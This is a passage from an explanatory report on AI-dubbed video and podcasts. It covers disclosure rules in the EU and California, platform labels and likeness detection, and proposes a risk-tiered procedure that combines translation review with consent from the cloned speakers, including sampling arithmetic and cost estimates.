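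The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* also offers deployers an optional EU icon in three variants. A dubbed podcast needs an audible label too, since an icon on a web page is little use to someone listening while driving. Under the guidelines, a notice at the beginning isn't enough if people are likely to join later.

Reed Smith reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents member states, judged the code adequate in July. Signing it makes enforcement more predictable but doesn't prove that a company has complied.

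### California's transparency law

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026, after an amendment delayed it by seven months. It covers companies that make generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users and offer them to people in California. These companies must provide a free tool for detecting content from their own systems. They must also put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio that the systems generate. The disclosure gives the company's name, the system and version, the date and a unique identifier. A company that violates the act can be fined $5,000 for each day the violation continues.

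A cloned Spanish soundtrack from a large dubbing service would fall under this rule as AI-generated audio. The service must also offer its users a visible or audible label, but users can decide whether to include it. If the vitamin company dubbed the pharmacist's video with such a tool, it could leave out the label without breaking this law, but in the EU it would probably have to label the dub.

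The law exempts services that offer only films, television and similar material not made by users. A streaming service with its own AI dubs might therefore be exempt, but a video platform that offers creators a dubbing tool would not be. From 1 January 2027, the amendment will also require large platforms to look for standard provenance data in uploads, show users what they find and avoid knowingly removing it.

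### Platform labels and reposted clips

YouTube marks videos with automatic dubs as "auto-dubbed" in the video description. Meta shows viewers a notice that Meta AI translated a reel and lets them turn translations off. Meta's notice is harder to miss because it appears with the reel, while YouTube viewers may have to open the description to see the label.

YouTube's label may not satisfy European law if the dub counts as a deepfake. The Commission says a disclosure isn't clear if people can easily overlook it or if it is hidden under layers of menus. The Commission doesn't name YouTube, and a regulator would have to look at everything the viewer sees, including the soundtrack menu.

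The "Auto-dubbed" label also doesn't show whether the voice is a stock voice or a copy of the speaker's, or whether anyone checked the translation. YouTube is testing a feature that changes the speaker's lips to match the dub, and the label wouldn't show that change either.

Suppose someone takes ten seconds from the pharmacist's Spanish video and posts them elsewhere. The "Auto-dubbed" label stays in YouTube's description. A C2PA record may also be lost, since C2PA notes that many publishers strip attached data from files. If the original record stayed with the clip, its fingerprint would no longer match the shortened file. A watermark might survive, but viewers can't hear it. A label displayed over the picture throughout the video would remain in the clip, where all viewers could see it.

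A watermark can also help people find a lost record. The company can keep a copy of the record online and use a code in the watermark to look it up. C2PA calls this a soft binding. It works only if the new platform checks for the watermark and has access to the right detector. The Commission encourages platforms to preserve these marks, but Article 50 doesn't oblige a platform that only distributes the clip to do so.

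### Likeness detection

People can also search for videos that use a clone of their voice, even if the uploader has added no label or watermark. YouTube's likeness detection looks for videos in which AI seems to have generated or altered a person's face. According to *Made on YouTube 2026* (Stout, 2026), YouTube launched the tool in late 2025 for members of its revenue-sharing programme. YouTube extended it to politicians, officials and journalists in March 2026 and has since opened it to all adults. People who find a match can use YouTube's privacy complaint process to ask for the video to be removed.

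The tool works best on dubs that alter the speaker's lips. If the vitamin company changed only the soundtrack, the pharmacist's real face would still be in the video and the system might find nothing suspicious. In September 2026, YouTube said it would add detection of speaking voices later that year. Stout says the purpose is to make matches more accurate, so it is unclear whether the system will find a cloned voice in a video that doesn't show the speaker's face.

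Voice detection can also flag dubs that the speaker has authorised. A podcaster with 20 dubbed soundtracks could get a match for each one, along with any made by strangers. The system can't tell from the sound alone which dubs the podcaster authorised, so it would need a list of approved channels or a link to consent records. It also depends on people enrolling and reviewing their matches.

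## A procedure for checking meaning and consent together

A platform could use a list of approved channels to recognise the dubs a speaker had authorised, but somebody would still have to check their translation. Translation companies have standards for such checks, and studios listen to a dub before releasing it. A dub in a cloned voice also needs the consent of everyone whose voice it copies, and they have to consent to the same soundtrack that the translator checked.

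### What translation standards require

ISO's *Translation services* (ISO 17100, 2015), the main standard for translation companies, distinguishes "revision", in which someone compares the translation with the original, from "review", in which a subject specialist reads only the translation. A Spanish labour lawyer could review *Podemos descartar el cierre de quince plantas* and find nothing wrong, because only the English shows that the chief executive said the opposite. Anyone who buys a "reviewed" dub should ask which check the company did.

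Under ISO 17100, translators check their own work, a second person revises every translation, and a project manager confirms that the result meets the client's requirements. Barros (2017), in *ISO standards and working processes at the United Nations language services*, found that the UN's translators in New York did not meet the revision requirement because revisers checked only the work of junior colleagues. When Barros asked three certified companies about adopting the standard, compulsory revision came up as one of the hardest changes. Checking every translation in full against the original is therefore demanding even for professionals who work with written text.

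ISO 18587 (ISO, 2017), not ISO 17100, covers post-editing, in which a person corrects a machine translation. Full post-editing is meant to produce a result comparable to human translation, while light post-editing is meant to produce only a comprehensible text. "We can rule out closing fifteen plants" is comprehensible, so a light post-editor might leave it alone.

Translation companies disagree about whether a post-editor counts as the second person. According to ATC, a British association of these companies, some equate post-editing with revision, while others see it as a first translation that nobody has revised. For a cloned dub, the cautious choice is to treat post-editing as a first translation and have another bilingual person compare the dub with the original, because an editor who has spent hours reworking the software's sentences may stop noticing its mistakes.

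ISO is revising both standards. Crossley writes in *ISO 18587* that the new version of that standard will emphasize risk assessment more and help project managers decide whether a text is suitable for post-editing. Crossley expected it in October 2026, but DIN (2026), the German standards body, was still taking comments on a draft until 11 November. The draft's published contents list includes questions about suitability and an annex on software that estimates translation quality, but no heading mentions voices or consent.

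### Broadcasters that don't allow cloned dubs

Some publishers prohibit cloned dubs, no matter how well they are checked. Since 1 June 2026, the Swiss public broadcaster SRG SSR has prohibited its staff from cloning a real person's voice to dub their videos into another language. It makes exceptions for satire and programmes about AI, and allows other synthetic voices in dubs if they are labelled and don't mislead the audience.

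France Médias Monde's *Guide to Best Practices for the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further and prohibits all synthetic voices for dubbing "at this stage". The French international broadcaster also bans AI copies of the voices of public figures and journalists.

Both broadcasters want audiences to be able to trust that a recording is real. The speaker's consent and a perfect translation don't make a cloned recording real, so a ban is a reasonable choice for a news organisation. The procedure below is for publishers that allow clones. It includes both broadcasters' rule that a person must approve AI output before the public sees or hears it.

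### Eight steps for an hour-long interview

Suppose the host of an English-language business podcast interviews the car maker's chief executive for 60 minutes and wants a Spanish dub in both their voices. Together they speak 600 sentences. In the table, "established" means a published standard or normal studio practice includes the step, and "proposal" means the step goes beyond both.

| Step | What happens | Status |
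|---|---|---|
| 1. Consent | The host and the guest each state which languages, uses and period they allow | Proposal, modelled on actors' contracts |
| 2. Risk | The publisher decides how much harm a wrong sentence could do | Part of the planned ISO 18587 revision; the levels used here are a proposal |
| 3. Transcript | Someone corrects the English transcript against the recording, and the publisher locks it | Proposal |
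| 4. Translation | A bilingual editor corrects the software's Spanish script | Established |
| 5. Listening | A second bilingual person compares the finished dub with the original recording | Established as two separate checks; combining them is a proposal |
| 6. Approval | The host and the guest approve that exact soundtrack | Proposal |
| 7. Publication | The publisher gives a contact for reporting errors, and corrects or withdraws a faulty dub | Correction is established; the rules for withdrawal are a proposal |
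| 8. Regeneration | A new version of the dub goes through the checks again | Proposal |

The host has consented to Spanish and Portuguese dubs on any platform, with no end date. The chief executive has consented only to a Spanish dub in the podcast's own feed until the end of 2028. The publisher can use both clones only where these permissions overlap, so the chief executive's narrower terms apply. Any spoken consent statement should name the episode and the language.

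**Risk.** Thousands of workers could base decisions on what the chief executive says about closures, so the publisher sets the risk level to high. If only one passage in a recording is risky, such as a drug dose in a cooking podcast, the publisher can apply the stricter checks to that passage alone.

**Transcript.** Someone listens to the original recording and corrects the words and the speakers' names. The host and the guest then read the transcript, which requires no Spanish. The chief executive can add a note for the translator that by "tabled" she meant "postponed", but she can't change what she said, even to correct a wrong figure. The publisher then locks the transcript so that everyone works from the same text.

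The editor corrects the translated script before the software speaks it, and a second person checks the result by ear. Spiteri Miggiani explains in *Quality in interlingual AI dubbing* why correcting the script isn't enough. In two small studies in training settings, participants rated AI dubs against studio versions. They found that human experts were still needed for synchronisation, consistent and expressive voices, and sound design, as well as for translation.

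### Why a random sample is weak

To save time, the publisher might ask the second person to check a random 10% of the sentences. Suppose three of the 600 sentences say the opposite of the original. The sample misses them all if all three are among the 540 sentences that nobody checks. The probability of this is:

(540 ÷ 600) × (539 ÷ 599) × (538 ÷ 598) ≈ 0.73

The publisher would therefore get a clean report on a dub with three reversed sentences about 73% of the time. The table shows how this probability changes with larger samples, assuming the reviewer recognises every reversal in the sentences they check.

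| Sentences checked | Chance of missing all three | Chance of finding all three |
|---|---|---|
| 60 (10%) | 72.9% | 0.1% |
| 150 (25%) | 42.1% | 1.5% |
| 300 (50%) | 12.4% | 12.4% |
| 540 (90%) | 0.1% | 72.9% |
| 600 (100%) | 0% | 100% |

The reviewer would have to check 379 sentences for a 95% chance of finding at least one reversal, and 590 for a 95% chance of finding all three. If a sample turns up a reversal, the publisher should have the whole dub checked, because the unchecked sentences may contain others.

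Real reviewers also miss things. If a reviewer notices each reversal nine times out of ten, a full check finds all three only about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). This is another reason to have both an editor and a second listener.

Random samples are better suited to measuring a dubbing tool's error rate than to approving one interview. A platform could check a few thousand sentences from many dubs in each language to estimate how often the tool reverses a negation.

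### Full or targeted review

Targeted review focuses on the sentences where a mistake would probably do the most damage. Software lists sentences that contain negations, numbers, names, promises or accusations. It has to search both the English transcript and the Spanish dub, because the dub can contain a negation or name that isn't in the English.

Suppose the list has 180 sentences, and the dub contains these three reversals:

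- "We can't rule out closing fifteen plants" has lost its negation.
- "I never promised that" has become "I promised that".
- "We tabled the closures", meaning postponed them, has become "we put the closures up for discussion".

The list includes the two sentences with negations but probably not the one about tabling the closures. The times below assume it takes 20 seconds to compare one sentence of the script with the English.

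| Check | Sentences | Time on the script | Reversals within the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 10% | 60 | 20 minutes | 0.3 on average |
| Random 30% | 180 | 60 minutes | 0.9 on average |
| Targeted | 180 | 60 minutes | 2 |
| Full | 600 | 200 minutes | 3 |

In one hour, the targeted check covers more than twice as many reversals as the random check. This advantage depends on the example and would disappear if the dub's errors were all idioms, sarcasm or lines in the wrong person's voice. The targeted check also needs the locked transcript, because a misheard word would be wrong in both texts.

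Other software doesn't yet reliably find what the list leaves out. Zamaraeva and colleagues found that programs for estimating translation difficulty failed to pick out the famous lines in Soviet comedies. Quality scores that work without a reference translation also didn't track human judgments of how well those lines were translated. For a high-risk interview, full review is worth the extra time.

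### How a speaker approves a dub they can't understand

The chief executive speaks no Spanish, so she relies on the second bilingual person as an independent reviewer. ISO 17100 provides a useful test of who is qualified. As well as experience in the subject, revisers need a degree in translation, another degree plus two years of full-time translation experience, or five years of such experience. ATC notes that critics consider the requirements Eurocentric. A strict reading could exclude good reviewers in languages that few universities teach.

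After listening to the whole dub, the reviewer writes a short account in English of the passages where the translation is uncertain or involved a choice. Three entries might look like this:

| Time | What she said | What the dub says, explained in English | Question for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:20 | "We tabled the closures" | "We postponed the closures" | Is this what you meant? |
| 31:05 | "You", to a government minister | The formal word for "you" | Would you address the minister formally? |
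| 47:40 | "No closures are planned this year" | The same, but spoken faster so that "this year" fits | Do you accept the faster delivery? |

She can answer all three questions without knowing Spanish. The account should also include the host's questions. If the dub turned "Will you close plants?" into "Will you keep the plants open?", her correctly translated "yes" would become a false promise.

The reviewer has to be independent of the speaker as well as the dubbing company. A chief executive, for example, might be happy with a Spanish dub that makes her sound more reassuring than she was. For high-risk material, the speaker could choose from several qualified reviewers, and the publisher would pay the fee and receive the same written account as the speaker. The reviewer would then have to confirm that the dub is accurate, and the speaker would have to agree to be heard in it. Either could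 block the dub even if the other approved it.

This arrangement fails if the reviewer signs without listening. AVTE (2024), the European federation of audiovisual translators, wants rules to stop companies from using "dummies" to sign off AI output that nobody has reviewed. It also says revisers have a right to know when they are working on a machine translation. A signed record of the version, the hours worked and the changes made would make it easier to spot when a reviewer signed without listening. Even an honest reviewer can misunderstand a sentence, and the speaker would then approve the mistake without knowing it.

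### Correcting and withdrawing a published dub

The page for the Spanish episode should link to the English original and give an address for reporting errors in Spanish. If a listener reports a possible reversal of meaning, the publisher should take the dub down before investigating, because people may act on the sentence in the meantime. Minor errors, such as a mispronounced street name, can wait for the next version.

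ISO 17100 distinguishes a correction, which fixes the error, from corrective action, which removes its cause. Restoring the missing *no* would be a correction. If the editor had skipped that part of the script, the corrective action might be to have the editor mark each sentence as checked.

According to Barros, the UN's language services reissue published documents that need correcting and record the reasons. A podcast publisher should reissue the corrected episode and also announce the error at the start of the next Spanish episode, since people who have already heard an episode rarely listen again. The announcement should quote both the dub and the chief executive's actual words. A narrator should read it, because using the chief executive's cloned voice would make her appear to say something else she never said.

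The chief executive may also withdraw her consent even if the translation is correct, and the contract then determines what happens to the finished dub. Her right to demand removal of a dub that changes her meaning should never expire.

If software generates the dub again, the old approval no longer applies. The reviewer can compare the old and new Spanish transcripts to find which words have changed, then check those sentences against the English. The reviewer also has to listen to the new audio, since the same words can come out with different stress or in the wrong voice. If a platform may replace dubs without notice, the publisher should upload its own finished soundtrack instead of relying on the automatic one.

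### What full review would cost

Comparing the original and the dub by ear takes at least two hours, because each is an hour long. The other times in this estimate are assumptions.

| Task | Time |
|---|---|
| Correct and lock the English transcript | 90 minutes, once per recording |
| Correct the Spanish script, at 20 seconds a sentence | 200 minutes |
| Listen to both soundtracks, with an hour for pauses and notes | 180 minutes |
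| Write the account and discuss it with the speakers | 30 minutes |
| Total | 500 minutes, or 8 hours 20 minutes |

Checking one Spanish dub would cost about $333, assuming a rate of $40 an hour. Checking dubs in twenty languages would take about 138 hours and cost more than $5,500.

Better tools could reduce this time. In *CHORUS*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested an AI system that gives translators separate suggestions on accuracy, terminology, style and other aspects of quality. Thirty licensed English-Chinese translators finished 33.8% faster with it than with an ordinary chatbot. A similar reduction for the Spanish script would cut 200 minutes to about 132, and the whole job to just over seven hours. The translators worked on written text, so the study gives no reason to expect faster listening.

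ATAA's *Machine-translated subtitling*, a statement by French audiovisual translators, argues that correcting machine output takes more time and energy than hiring professionals directly. ATAA's members have an interest in that conclusion, but the CHORUS study doesn't refute it, because both groups of results came from people working with AI. A publisher could test the claim by timing a few episodes done each way.

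### Different requirements for different risks

Many videos earn less than $333, so requiring full review of every dub would end most low-cost dubbing. Viewers who can't understand the original would lose cooking lessons and travel videos in which a wrong sentence does little harm. Publishers can avoid this by matching the checks to the risk.

| Risk | Examples | Before publication | Reviewer time for an hour of speech |
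|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Travel, games, hobbies | Everyone whose voice is cloned agrees to the language; a label states that nobody has checked the translation | None |
| Medium | School lessons, product reviews, most business interviews | A locked transcript and targeted review, including listening to the selected lines | About 3 hours |
| High | Doses, legal advice, elections, serious accusations, mass job losses | All eight steps, with full review | More than 8 hours |

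Dubs at every risk level require the guest's consent, because a harmless subject doesn't give anyone the right to use the guest's voice. The label for low-risk dubs follows SRG SSR's rule that AI translations published without human review must be clearly identified.

AVTE objects to proposals that would leave reality shows and daytime soap operas to machines while experienced translators handle prestigious titles. It argues that poor translation of popular programmes would widen the gap between privileged and disadvantaged audiences. Sorting by possible harm partly addresses this objection. A reality show in which one contestant accuses another of theft would count as high-risk, while an acclaimed film about a walking holiday might not. But people who mostly watch low-risk videos would still hear more bad translations.

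Creators also have a reason to call their videos low-risk. A platform could use software to search the transcript for doses, named people and accusations and, if it finds any, hold back the dub until the creator arranges a review. This would catch obvious cases but miss any dose the software failed to recognise.

### Who bears the remaining errors

Some errors will get through at every level of checking. Listeners may act on them, and the speaker's reputation may suffer, though neither the listeners nor the speaker chose how much checking to pay for. The publisher made that choice and benefits from the larger audience, so it should pay for corrections and compensate anyone seriously harmed. A platform that makes and publishes dubs by default has made much of that choice itself and should share the cost.

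ISO 17100 applies a similar rule to translation companies, which keep full responsibility for work they subcontract. A dubbing company shouldn't be able to shift the blame to a freelance reviewer who worked carefully and missed one sentence, though a reviewer who signed without listening does deserve some blame.

For low-risk dubs, viewers carry more of the risk. A label warns them, but it helps most when they can switch to the original or find another source. Someone who speaks only a language with few human translations may have neither option, and is also more likely to get a dub made by software that handles their language badly.
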